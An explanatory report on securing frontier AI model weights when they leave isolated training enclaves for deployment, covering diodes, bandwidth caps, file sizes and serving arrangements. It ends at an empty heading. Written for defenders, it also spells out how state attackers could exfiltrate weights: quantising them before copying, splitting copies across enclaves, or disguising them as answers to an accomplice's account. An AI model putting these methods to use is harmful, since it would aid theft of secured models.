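# Moving trained AI model weights from an isolated training cluster to deployment data centers

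## Why does deploying a model break the isolation of its training cluster?

Developers usually train a large AI model in a training cluster, where thousands of specialized chips run together for weeks or months, and then copy it to deployment data centers, where it answers users' requests. The deployment data centers may be in other countries and belong to other companies. Copying files this way is routine for ordinary software, but some developers expect their models to become worth stealing for a foreign intelligence service. Security researchers advise them to train such models on an isolated network that no large file can leave. Deployment breaks that isolation because the finished model is itself a large file, and it has to leave the network before any other data center can run it.

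Most of that file consists of weights, which are numbers arranged in very large matrices. Training adjusts these numbers step by step until the model performs well. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights. To deploy the model, the developer bundles the weights into a release package with a configuration file, a tokenizer (which splits text into the units the model processes), a manifest of the contents and digital signatures. The training enclave is the isolated network where training happens, and a serving site is a data center that loads the weights to answer requests. An export event is one authorized transfer out of the enclave, and here the term does not refer to export-control law.

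### Why one theft is enough

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research institute RAND whose terms later standards use, singled out weights because they hold the whole result of an expensive process. A rival who wanted to reproduce them would need the training data, the algorithms and the computing power. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who already has the weights needs only the model's architecture and enough chips for inference, which means running the model on new requests. The architecture is a much smaller secret, and the thief might work it out from the weights themselves. RAND put the cost of inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. Prices have changed since 2024, but making a model still costs vastly more than running a stolen one.

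Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a conference talk on protecting data centers, that whoever steals the weights can also remove the safety training that the developer added before release. The developer can no longer see who uses the stolen copy or for what, and cannot turn it off.

A company can't undo the theft of model weights the way it can replace a stolen password within minutes, because the stolen copy keeps working wherever it is. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. That count is based on press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

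Every additional copy of the weights is therefore a liability. RAND catalogued 38 methods of attack, one of which is to search for extra, less secure copies of the same data, and warned that one such copy is enough to undo an otherwise comprehensive security system. An export event deliberately creates an extra copy. Exports also happen repeatedly, and small risks of an irreversible loss add up. If, for illustration, each export event carried an independent 1 percent chance of theft, the probability of at least one theft after 50 events would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 percent.

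### The attacker that SL5 assumes

The protection a cluster needs depends on who is trying to get in. RAND sorted attackers into five classes and defined a security level to match each. Security Level 1 should stop amateurs, and Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees. Level 4 should stop the standard operations of leading intelligence services. The top states can run more than 100 such operations a year. Security Level 5 (SL5) should stop the handful of operations that the most capable states give top priority.

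The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data center operators, has since drafted a standard for defending against the same attacker. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) keeps the figures from RAND's definition, which describes an operation equivalent to about 1,000 experts with skills years ahead of anything public. The experts work for years, spend up to $1 billion, and use infrastructure and secret access that their state built up over decades. They may recruit insiders, tamper with hardware before delivery, break into buildings, exploit network flaws that no vendor knows about, or read secrets from the electrical and timing behavior of machines.

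The absence of known flaws in a product is weak reassurance against such an opponent. RAND's benchmark for SL5 therefore calls for eight independent layers of security, so that the weights stay protected even if several fail. The attacker's patience matters as much as its budget, because an export takes the weights outside their usual defenses at a planned time that a fair number of people know in advance. A team with years to prepare can, for instance, infiltrate the firm that supplies the encryption equipment.

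No developer had reached SL5 when these documents appeared. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from the national security community. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads the Task Force, gave her personal guess that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3. The Task Force wants SL5 to be available as an option by 2028 or 2029. SL5 designs for moving weights are therefore targets, and nobody has yet tested one as a whole against the kind of attacker it is meant to stop.

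### Which way the data may flow

The simplest form of isolation is an air gap, meaning no connection to any outside network. A training cluster can't be completely sealed, though, because engineers have to bring in training data, code and software updates. High-security facilities often handle this with a data diode, a device whose hardware lets data pass in only one direction. A common design is an optical fiber with a light source at one end and only a light sensor at the other. Even an intruder who controls every computer on both sides cannot send data back through the diode, because the receiving end has no transmitter.

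Everything then depends on which way the diode points.

An inward-only diode protects the secrecy of the weights by letting data and code flow into the enclave while letting nothing out through the link. An attacker may still hide malicious code in the incoming stream, and that code could sabotage a training run, but it cannot send the weights out through the link. The diode also stops the developer from sending out the release package. It blocks the model's answers too, so the developer cannot keep the weights in the enclave and serve users from there.

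An outward-pointing diode lets the weights leave and blocks commands from coming back in. Someone who captures the serving site cannot use the link to log in to the training enclave, request a different file or steer malicious code already planted inside, which helps protect the next model while it is still in training. The diode does nothing to keep the weights already sent secret. That now depends entirely on the receiving site, and attackers will target that site if it is easier to break into than the enclave.

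An outward diode has a further weakness: malicious code inside the enclave can send files through it without instructions from outside. An attacker can write the code in advance to find the weights and send them over the fast one-way link. This works if the attacker has some way to collect the data at the far end. The diode does not control which files enter it, so somebody must do that separately.

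Installing one diode in each direction restores a two-way connection, but it can still be worth doing because each direction then has its own checkpoint where equipment can inspect and limit the traffic. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 serving sites that combine diodes with strict partitioning of the system and protocols mathematically proven to be correct. RAND holds that operators could build such sites now from proven technology. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them a poor fit for general use. If RAND is right, a receiving site can be made secure enough to provide the protection that an outward diode does not, but only for a narrow set of customers.

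### The bandwidth cap and the one file that does not fit

A diode restricts the direction in which data can flow, but not the amount. For an enclave that must send something out, Thiergart and colleagues therefore add an outbound bandwidth cap, a limit built into hardware on how fast data can leave. A model's legitimate outputs, such as text, test results and summaries, are small, while frontier model weights, according to RAND, already took up terabytes in 2024. If the cap is high enough for the outputs but far too low for the weights, a thief who has beaten every other defense would still need a very long time to copy the weights out. The cap works even if nobody notices the attempt, which makes it especially useful against attackers who are good at avoiding detection.

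The calculation takes one line. A byte is eight bits, so

time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes ÷ rate in bits per second.

Copying out 1 terabyte of weights takes about 2.5 years at 100 kilobits per second, but about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, an ordinary speed for an office network. The 100-kilobit figure is only an illustration. Thiergart and colleagues leave the right threshold as an open question and say each organization should base it on the size of its models and the threat it faces.

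RAND's benchmark for Level 4 already includes hardware limits on output rate, but the experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about whether such caps are practical. Some thought they were an extremely useful defense that legitimate users would hardly notice, while others thought they were ineffective and impossible to impose without severely harming legitimate use. Whether a cap is practical must depend partly on what the enclave has to send. How much room it leaves for paying users' traffic has to be calculated separately.

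Even a cap that everyone can accept gives limited protection. At 100 kilobits per second, copying the weights takes about two and a half years, but the SL5 attacker has years, so the cap protects the weights only if the model loses most of its value in that time. The cap also applies to each exit separately. If ten enclaves hold the same weights, each behind its own 100-kilobit cap, an attacker inside all of them can copy a different tenth from each and finish in about 93 days. A cap also does little to protect secrets that are small. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) observe in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of the techniques behind a model.

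Thiergart and colleagues say that their cap depends on the protected models being much larger than anything that has to cross the boundary, and they call for other controls where this is not the case. Deployment breaks this condition because a release package contains the weights, which makes it the one legitimate transfer as large as the theft the cap is meant to prevent. To send 1 terabyte in a day, the developer needs a link of about 93 megabits per second, more than 900 times the illustrative cap. A thief with access to that link could also transfer the terabyte in a day.

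No cap can block theft of the weights and still allow their release, because the limiter only counts bits, and an authorized copy of the weights contains the same bits as a stolen one. The developer could lift the cap for a few hours for each release, but an attacker who controlled the mechanism for lifting it could lift it too. A separate exit used only for releases has the same weakness. Both options replace a fixed physical limit with decisions about who may approve an export, which files it may contain, and which machine may receive it. An attacker can bribe, deceive or impersonate the people who make those decisions, or corrupt the software that carries them out, but none of these attacks works on a limiter that has no setting for letting the weights through.

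### Weight Enclaves

The SL5 standard addresses the problem by keeping the cap and sending large files out another way. It is a preliminary draft (version 0.1, March 2026) that Thiergart and colleagues expect to revise substantially. Their design has an outer and an inner zone. The outer zone, the SL5 Network, has no connection to any external network, though it may span several sites joined by encrypted links. Researchers work there, and AI models may run experimental code there in confined environments. The inner zone consists of Weight Enclaves, which hold the weights and every system that needs direct access to them, whether for training, inference, fine-tuning or studying a model's internal workings. A training enclave is one kind of Weight Enclave. Only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed may run in a Weight Enclave, and programmers may not work there interactively.

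Each Weight Enclave occupies a single physical facility. A developer may set up several in different places but may not connect them directly by network. Anything too large for the outbound cap must travel between them on encrypted physical media, under physical safeguards that the draft does not specify. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this is a heavy restriction. Training one model across several sites may be infeasible under it, since the sites would normally exchange huge volumes of data constantly. They suggest carrying one day's updates between sites on physical media, but call the idea speculative. They also leave open whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a state attacker, even with several encryption devices in a row.

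The draft requires systems that run inference on a protected model to be inside a Weight Enclave. This implies, though the draft does not dwell on it, that any serving site that receives the weights must itself be a Weight Enclave, with the same construction and vetted staff and its own cap. The draft also bars publicly accessible systems from the entire SL5 Network. It is written for a laboratory that is close to automating its own AI research and would gain more from using a model internally than from selling access to it. The draft offers no design for a developer that wants to sell access to the same model over the internet from commercial data centers.

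Two years earlier, RAND had left the same gap in its SL5 benchmark, which puts the weights on a completely isolated network "except for production use". RAND said developers will need more research before they can run production models at that level. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart listed as an unsolved problem whether inference could continue at SL5 at all.

A developer that still intends to deploy has three options. It can keep the weights in the training enclave and let only the model's answers cross the boundary. It can have authorized people approve, sign and encrypt the checkpoint before it moves to a second facility that is as secure as the first. Or it can send out the encrypted weights and release the decryption key only to a machine whose hardware has proved what software it is running. A thief who has the encrypted file needs only the key, which is typically 256 bits long. At 100 kilobits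 per second, a key of that length would leave in less than three milliseconds under the bandwidth cap.

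## What has to be moved, how often, and how do developers move it today?

How well each of the three options works depends on how large a release package is and how often one leaves the enclave. A developer that exports a model twice a year can guard and monitor each copy for the whole journey, but one that sends out new weights every few hours needs a fast, always-on link, which a thief can also use.

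### What goes in the package and what stays behind

A serving machine needs only a few files. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is a Chinese open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights) that anyone has been able to download since July 2026. LLM Gateway's *Kimi K3 Open Weights Are Out* (2026) lists the download's contents as the weights, a configuration file, deployment instructions and a license. A private release package also has a manifest and signatures so each serving site can check what it received.

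The configuration file describes the architecture, such as the number of layers and their width, because the serving software needs this information to arrange the weights. Anyone who steals the package also gets this description, so they do not have to work out the architecture.

A training checkpoint contains much more than the weights. According to *FastPersist* (2024), it also holds the optimizer's data, the position in the training data and the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large each adjustment to the weights is. The optimizer is the algorithm that makes these adjustments. For large models it is usually Adam, which keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients (which show the direction in which the weight should move) and one of their squares. Training software usually also keeps a 32-bit master copy of each weight, because a 16-bit number is too coarse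 to register very small adjustments.

A serving machine uses neither the averages nor the master copy, so the developer can leave both in the enclave. A thief who steals the model can then still retrain it, but has to build up the averages from zero. Training that resumes without them can go through large spikes or noisy updates, according to *LLMTailor* (2026).

Developers also save intermediate checkpoints so that they don't lose weeks of work in a crash. Those should stay inside the cluster too. A thief who stole a checkpoint from before the safety training would not have to remove that training, and a series of checkpoints would show how the model developed.

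The training code should stay in the training cluster because it contains techniques a rival would want, but separating it from the serving code takes some work. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a serving library that takes its model definitions directly from the training software, which lets engineers compare the two exactly. A developer with this setup has to extract the definitions first, or every release will include part of the training software.

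### How large the files are

File size is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes per parameter. In the usual mixed-precision arrangement, a full checkpoint takes 14 bytes per parameter, which *TierCheck* (2026) breaks down as 2 for the 16-bit weight, 4 for the master copy and 4 for each of the optimizer's two running averages.

| File | Bytes per parameter | 1 trillion parameters | Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) |
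|---|---|---|---|
| Full Adam checkpoint | 14 | 14 TB | 39.2 TB |
| Weights at 16 bits | 2 | 2 TB | 5.6 TB |
| Weights at 8 bits | 1 | 1 TB | 2.8 TB |
| Weights at 4 bits | 0.5 | 0.5 TB | 1.4 TB |

These are calculated sizes, and the first row varies most in practice. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports a measured checkpoint of 1,863 GiB, or about 2.0 TB, for a model with 166.7 billion parameters. That is 12 bytes per parameter, because the software rebuilds the 16-bit weights from the master copy after loading. According to *M+Adam* (2026), developers need 8 bytes per parameter if they keep Adam's averages in 16 bits, or 6 if they also drop the 32-bit master copy. Some checkpoints are larger. The industry consortium MLCommons runs a storage benchmark whose largest model has 1 trillion parameters. The memory maker Micron, which helped design the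 benchmark, puts its largest checkpoint at 18 TB.

The 16-bit row agrees well with real files. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 247.2 GB for Nemotron-3 Super, an open NVIDIA model with 120 billion parameters, or 2.06 bytes per parameter. Other models ship with fewer bits per parameter. NVIDIA lists DeepSeek V4 Pro with its experts in 4 bits and its other parameters in 8. Experts are parallel blocks, only a few of which the model uses for each token. They usually hold most of the parameters, so a package in this format is probably not much larger than the size in the 4-bit row.

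Smaller formats speed up theft as well as releases. An intruder inside the enclave could convert the weights to 4 bits, with some loss of quality, before sending them out. At the illustrative cap of 100 kilobits per second, sending out Kimi K3 would take 14 years at 16 bits but three and a half years at 4 bits. A developer should therefore base the cap on the size of the smallest version worth stealing, even if it plans to release a larger one.

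### Why one model means many transfers

Every new version of a model needs a new package. The developer may also retrain the model between versions to correct a fault. Even a small correction can change weights throughout the file, so it is simplest to send the whole file again.

Some fixes leave the main model's weights unchanged, so developers don't have to move those weights again. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes classifiers, which are separate models that monitor the main model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of dangerous answers about weapons. If someone finds a way around them, the company can train a new classifier on examples of the attack.

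Developers can also send less by using adapters. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behavior, for example for one customer or task, while the original weights stay fixed. The most common type pairs each *d* × *d* matrix with two thin matrices that together hold 2*dr* numbers, where *r* is a small number the developer chooses. The adapter is then 2*r*/*d* as large as the matrix. With *d* = 8,192 and *r* = 16, this is 0.39 percent, or about 8 GB for a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits. Sending that file under the 100-kilobit cap would take about a week, so a developer who can wait that long could send adapters without opening a larger exit. A thief who took an adapter would still need the main weights to use it.

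Using several kinds of chips adds more transfers. Jang reports in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Anthropic trains and deploys its models on NVIDIA's graphics processors, Google's TPUs, and Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia, and that in November 2025 it became the first frontier developer to partner with all three major clouds (Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure). In October 2025, OpenAI announced deals to add Broadcom and AMD chips to its NVIDIA machines.

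The developer may not need to export a separate file for each of these chips. Training and serving software often share a generic file format, and the serving software splits, joins or rearranges the matrices as it loads them. One export can then serve several kinds of chip, but the software that rearranges the weights must read them unencrypted at the serving site. If the developer instead converts the files inside the enclave, less software at the serving site has to handle unencrypted weights, but the enclave has to export one file per format. Either way, every serving site needs its own copy.

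### Reinforcement learning can require new weights at every step

These transfers all happen after training or between rounds of it, but reinforcement learning can require transfers during training.

In this stage a model improves by trial and error. It attempts many tasks, a program scores the results, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely before the model tries again. Generating these attempts takes over 70 percent of the total time, according to Jiang and colleagues. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports that specialized software generates them up to 12 times faster than general training software. Developers therefore often generate attempts on one group of chips and train on another. In the Laguna experiments, the generating group was two to three times as large as the training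 group.

The generating machines need new weights after each update, because otherwise the trainer learns from an older model's mistakes. Some systems allow a short delay; *AuroraRL* (2026), for example, lets the generators run exactly one step behind. The arrangement that *When Shards Fly* (2026) studies allows no delay, so training and generation both stop until the slowest machine has finished overwriting its old weights.

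Engineers have worked to shorten that wait. *Every Step Evolves* (2025) describes a trillion-parameter system that synchronizes in under a second. *fabric-lib* (2025) and *FlashNext-RL* (2026) report times for machines on a fast shared network. *TensorHub* (2026) and Jiang and colleagues also report tests of transfers to another site.

| Work | What it sends | Distance | Time per update |
|---|---|---|---|
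| *fabric-lib* | Full weights, 1 trillion parameters | Fast shared network | 1.3 seconds |
| *FlashNext-RL* | Full weights, about 260 GB | Fast shared network | 15–18 seconds |
| *TensorHub* | Full weights, 9 billion parameters | Another data center | 2.5 seconds for the first copy |
| Jiang and colleagues | Full weights, 1 trillion parameters | Two Amazon cloud regions | 87.5 minutes, without saving and loading |
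| Jiang and colleagues | Changed weights only, 1 trillion parameters | Two Amazon cloud regions | 150–300 seconds |

The two trillion-parameter results from Jiang and colleagues come from an artificial model they built for speed tests. Sending only the changes works because 16-bit numbers are coarse. In the format they used, the next number after 0.5039 is 0.5078. One training step at their learning rate moves a weight by roughly a millionth, which the 32-bit master copy records but the 16-bit copy usually rounds away. In six open models, only 0.6 to 1.2 percent of the 16-bit values changed per step. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) uses the same effect to shrink updates by up to about 100 times without losing information.

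Commercial developers already generate training attempts at several sites. Fireworks AI's *Kimi K3 on Fireworks*, a vendor's account of its own product, describes how Cursor, the maker of an AI coding tool, runs reinforcement learning across three or four clusters around the world, with updates at least 98 percent smaller than the full weights. In the same account, the production machines that answer customers also generate attempts for training. Machines used this way receive a model's weights before its developer has released it.

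If the generating machines are outside the enclave, every update has to be exported. Making the updates smaller doesn't solve the problem, because a link that can carry them can also carry the whole model. Jiang and colleagues tested both updates and full checkpoints over the same object storage, and the full checkpoint took less than an hour and a half. The developer could slow the link down, but the whole model could still get out within days. In Jiang and colleagues' tests on the 120-billion-parameter model, an update was 2.4 percent of the size of the checkpoint when 3 percent of the values changed. If the developer throttled the link until one such update took three hours, the whole model would take 3 ÷ 0.024 = 125 hours, or about five days.

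An intercepted update that records only which bits have changed is of little use by itself. But a thief who has copied one complete version of the weights can keep that copy current by collecting every later update.

The updates also leave copies along the way. In *RollArt* (2025), the trainer writes new weights to a separate store, and the generating machines fetch them when ready. AuroraRL puts a relay in each region. These arrangements save time and bandwidth, but the developer also has to protect each store or relay because valuable data passes through it.

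Under the draft SL5 standard, the generating machines would belong in a Weight Enclave. If that enclave were at another site, their updates might have to wait for the daily physical delivery that Thiergart and colleagues suggested. Based on figures that Jiang and colleagues cite for Kimi K2, an earlier trillion-parameter model, one step takes about 3.9 hours, or 2.8 hours with faster generation. Generators that received new weights once a day would therefore fall six to nine steps behind, while AuroraRL allows a lag of only one step. Whether training still works well with that delay would need to be tested. Keeping the generators inside the training enclave avoids the delay, but the enclave then needs space and power for their chips, which may outnumber the training chips.

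### What developers disclose about current practice

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced that it had put the model under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which involves more than 100 security controls. Two people must authorize access to the weights, and employees' computers may run only approved programs. Anthropic had also introduced limits on outbound bandwidth, which it called preliminary.

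Unlike the SL5 cap, those limits depended on detection. They were meant to force a thief to create unusual traffic that security systems could detect and block. Anthropic expected to lower them over time until it became very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed. This detection is likely to work worst during a release, when a very large outgoing file is normal.

ASL-3 was aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. The policy behind the standard, as quoted in a critic's LessWrong post, *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, covers state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques but excludes sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. An SL5 attacker could recruit such insiders. In its full report, Anthropic said its first implementation would almost certainly not be perfect.

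OpenAI and Google have said more about the controls they aim for than about controls that already work. Jang recounts that in May 2024 OpenAI put confidential computing on AI chips, which protects data in hardware while a chip is working on it, first in its list of secure infrastructure. The same month, Google DeepMind listed TPUs with this capability under the highest security level of its Frontier Safety Framework, which it matched roughly to SL5. At a workshop in October 2025, a Google representative told Jang that TPUs did not support it yet.

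Anthropic's cloud partnerships suggest that its weights are in data centers run by at least three other companies. Two-party authorization probably applies when Anthropic sends a copy to one of them, but the announcement does not mention releases. Neither the announcement nor Jang's survey gives the number of serving sites, the file format, or the transfer method.

The lack of any reported theft during a transfer is weak evidence that current methods are safe. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think tank report based on input from 21 security experts, notes that most AI companies do not have to report incidents. OpenAI did not notify the authorities after a significant breach in 2023, because it judged that the attacker had acted alone. The same report concludes that AI data centers are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers.

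### A year of deliveries for one model

Without published figures, a count must rest on assumptions. Suppose a developer has one model with 1 trillion parameters and releases four versions of it a year. Each version needs two corrections that change the full weights, for a total of 12 full releases a year. The developer serves the model from ten sites with three kinds of chip, one kind at each site. It also sends every site one adapter a month, and exports the full weights as a generic 2 TB file at 16-bit precision.

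| Type of delivery | Calculation | Deliveries a year | Data delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 12 releases × 10 sites | 120 | 240 TB |
| Adapters | 12 adapters × 10 sites | 120 | about 1 TB |
| Total without remote reinforcement learning | | 240 | about 241 TB |
| Reinforcement learning updates | 500 steps × 2 remote sites | 1,000 | about 48 TB |

The last row assumes one training run of 500 steps and updates of 2.4 percent of the full weights. At three hours per step, the run would take about two months. The row leaves out the complete copy that each remote site needs at the start.

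The number of times the full weights leave the enclave depends on where the developer makes the copies. If it exports each release once and copies the encrypted file outside, it makes 12 exports a year. Converting the files for three kinds of chip inside the enclave raises this to 36, and sending every site its own copy directly from the enclave raises it to 120. At the purely illustrative 1 percent chance of theft per export, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 11 percent for 12 exports and 70 percent for 120. Remote reinforcement learning would add 1,000 deliveries, all of which the developer can avoid by keeping the generating machines in the enclave.

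## Can the transfer be avoided by serving users from the training site?

A developer that answers every request from the site where it trained the model doesn't need to send the weights to other data centers. How safe this is depends on where on the site the serving machines are and who can send them requests.

### Where to put the serving machines

The simplest arrangement puts the serving machines inside the training enclave. They load the weights over the enclave's internal network, so the developer never has to assemble a release package, and only requests and answers cross the boundary. But a public model accepts text, images and files from anyone with an account, and the machines that open those files would share a network with the training chips. An attacker who finds a flaw in the image-decoding software, for example, could take over a serving machine by uploading a picture. The attacker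 could then search for everything a release package would have excluded, including the training code, the intermediate checkpoints and the unfinished next model.

A separate serving enclave in the same facility, with its own boundary and its own cap on outbound data, keeps users away from the training enclave, but the weights must then be moved between the two. A release package is too large for the training enclave's cap, so under the SL5 draft staff would carry it across on an encrypted drive. Someone could still copy or swap the drive, but the trip is short, stays within the area protected by the site's own guards, and involves no courier or cloud company. An attacker who captures the serving enclave gets the released model and nothing newer. The cost of this arrangement is hard to estimate because Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether a Weight Enclave (the inner zone that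 holds the weights) needs its own rack, room or building.

The developer can also keep the model for internal use. Requests then come only from employees and from AI agents on the company's isolated network, so an attacker has to recruit an employee or hide malicious instructions in data that the company brings in. Thiergart and colleagues want staff to hold all such data in a separate staging area until it passes screening, but they concede that no screening method yet works reliably against a sophisticated attacker. The agents are also a risk, and Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, count autonomous agents among a data center's insiders.

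Internal use is the only one of these arrangements that complies with the SL5 draft, because serving the public from the training site requires adding an outside connection that the draft prohibits.

### A connection that never closes

In the earlier example, the developer exported a 2 TB file 12 times a year. Each export takes about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second, so the outgoing link is in use for about 53 hours a year. Serving the public from the training site replaces these scheduled transfers with a two-way channel that is open all 8,760 hours of the year, and an attacker can probe it at any time for the price of a subscription.

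A developer that exports the weights has the same kind of channel at every serving site. In the example, co-location reduces the number of these channels from ten to one. An attacker who gets through the remaining channel could reach all of the developer's work in progress if the serving machines are in the training enclave, but only one copy of the released model if they are in a separate enclave, as at any other serving site. For a public service, the separate enclave is clearly better, even though it requires a transfer across the building.

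Guo and Tomlinson call the machine at the outer end of the channel an AI gateway. It checks who is asking, limits how much each customer may use, filters requests and answers, and passes each request to a suitable server. They consider it a critical chokepoint, and note that the usual rules about which user may call which function often work poorly here because prompts are long and general. Outsiders can attack the gateway more easily than any other machine, so it should hold no weights and sit outside the outbound cap. One data diode can carry requests from the gateway into the serving enclave, and a second, capped diode can carry answers back.

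Even a perfect cap does not prevent distillation, in which an attacker sends huge numbers of queries and trains a cheaper model to imitate the answers. Thiergart and colleagues list a model's outputs among the assets to protect for this reason. But a customer can do this wherever the model runs, so distillation is a reason to limit the model to internal use, not a reason for or against serving the public from the training site.

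### How much bandwidth the answers need

A token of English text is about four characters long, or 4 bytes. A model that writes 1 billion tokens a day therefore sends out 4 GB a day, which requires

1,000,000,000 × 4 × 8 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 370,000 bits per second, or 370 kilobits per second.

Suppose the weights take up 1 TB and the developer caps the link at this rate. A thief using the whole link would need 1,000 GB ÷ 4 GB per day = 250 days to copy them. At 1 trillion tokens a day, the answers would need 370 megabits per second, and a thief could copy the weights in 6 hours. In general, the copying time in days is the size of the weights divided by the size of one day's answers.

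A service that supplies one billion tokens a day is small. It could give a million people 1,000 tokens each, or about 750 words. Giving a billion people the same amount would take one trillion tokens a day.

Large providers handle more than that. In late October 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company's model APIs, the interfaces through which customers' software uses its models, were processing nearly 32 billion tokens per minute (Search Engine Roundtable, *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%*, 2026). That is about 46 trillion tokens a day.

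Only some of those tokens would count against an outbound cap. The total combines several models and covers tokens processed, which normally include customers' requests as well as the answers. The Decoder argued that an earlier, broader Google total, 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month across all its products, mostly reflected computing effort rather than real usage. The table therefore also shows the result if only one token in a hundred were part of an answer that left the site.

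| Output tokens a day | Data sent out a day | Average rate | Time to copy 1 TB of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 1.1 GB | 100 kb/s | 2.5 years |
| 1 billion | 4 GB | 370 kb/s | 250 days |
| 461 billion (1 percent of Google's API total) | 1.8 TB | 171 Mb/s | 13 hours |
| 1 trillion | 4 TB | 370 Mb/s | 6 hours |
| 46 trillion (all of Google's API total) | 184 TB | 17 Gb/s | 8 minutes |

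The discount changes the answer from minutes to hours, which is still far too short for a cap to protect the weights.

The developer also has to raise the cap as traffic grows. Google (2025) reported 7 billion tokens per minute a year earlier, less than a quarter of the latest figure, and *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports a 40 percent increase over the last three months. If traffic quadruples in a year and the cap rises with it at a constant percentage rate from 370 kilobits per second, a thief who starts on the first day has all the weights after about 176 days, instead of 250 with a fixed cap.

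The averages in the table also make the defender's position look better than it is, because people do not spread their requests evenly over the day. If the busiest hour brings twice the average traffic, a link that can handle that hour has half its capacity unused over the whole day. A thief could use the spare capacity to copy out the weights in the same 250 days or 6 hours, without slowing down anyone's answers. The developer could set the cap closer to the average only by making users wait at busy times.

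The link speed needed also depends on the output's format. Chat services usually display an answer as the model writes it. If the serving machine sent every token in its own internet packet, at least 40 bytes of addressing would accompany each 4 bytes of text, and a billion tokens a day would need a link fast enough to leak the weights in 23 days. The serving machine should therefore bundle many users' tokens together and have the gateway forward them separately. No similar method helps much with video. A 10 MB clip is as large as 2.5 million tokens, so 400 clips a day would fill a link sized for a billion bundled tokens a day.

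### Sending less through the boundary

Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to limit the data leaving the Weight Enclave. Systems that need large volumes of model output can go inside the enclave, so their traffic never reaches the boundary. Software in the enclave can also shrink the output before it leaves by combining many results into one, extracting only the necessary information, or removing thinking tokens, the working notes many models write before they answer. Or the protected model can send out only a high-level plan for an experiment, which a less capable model outside the enclave carries out. If the plan takes 1,000 tokens and the finished code 50,000, sending only the plan cuts the outgoing data by a factor of 50.

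A public service can follow some of this advice by withholding the thinking tokens and compressing the answers. Ordinary compression shrinks English text to roughly a third of its size, while a thief gains much less from compressing weights that are already in a compact format. At a billion tokens a day, compression would let the developer lower the cap to about 125 kilobits per second, and stealing the weights would then take about 750 days. But customers pay for the full text of their answers, so the service can't replace it with a summary. It also can't easily bring customers' own software into the enclave, where only tested and signed code may run.

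A service that writes a trillion tokens a day produces four times as much data daily as the 1 TB of weights, so it needs the other controls that the SL5 draft requires when outputs are not much smaller than the model. A service that writes a billion tokens a day produces only about 4 GB daily, but that adds up to 1.46 TB in a year, which is more than the model. Whether the output cap is enough for the smaller service depends on how long the weights stay worth stealing.

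Thiergart and colleagues also list controls to use alongside the cap, and a large service would have to rely on them much more heavily. One is bandwidth accounting, which could mean comparing the bytes that leave with the number of tokens the model has written. That would expose a thief who sends the weights over the link's unused capacity. A more careful thief would have an accomplice open a customer account, then send the weights disguised as answers to the accomplice's requests. To catch this, the developer could look for hidden data in the text, or rerun a random sample of requests on a separate machine and check that the model would plausibly give those answers. These checks help, but an SL5 attacker may be able to corrupt them or learn to stay below their thresholds. A hardware cap has neither weakness, but it no longer gives useful protection at a trillion tokens a day.

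### Why automated research suits this design better

The SL5 draft is mainly meant for a company that is close to automating its own AI research, and such a company may exist soon. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI, which expects automated researchers by 2028, and a January 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive wrote that AI might be able to build its next generation within one or two years.

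Automated research can still produce a lot of text. If 10,000 copies of a model work around the clock and each writes 50 tokens per second, they produce 43 billion tokens a day. Sending all of that out of the enclave would take 16 megabits per second, enough to steal 1 TB of weights in under six days. But most of the text is likely to be working notes that nobody outside needs to read. If 95 percent of it stays inside, the rate drops to 800 kilobits per second, and stealing the weights would take 116 days. Sending out short plans for lesser models to carry out would lengthen that further. The company can restrict output this way because it owns both ends of the connection and can decide what its researchers need to see.

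Serving internal researchers is also safer than serving the public, whose answers go straight to the internet, where a thief can collect them. Researchers' answers go only to the isolated outer zone of the SL5 Network, so a thief who gets the weights across the first boundary still has to get them across a second.

Other drawbacks of a single site matter less for research. A research job can wait in a queue, so the company can set the cap close to average traffic. Distance is rarely a problem for an experiment that runs for hours. An outage delays research but doesn't cut off paying customers.

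### Chips, power and people

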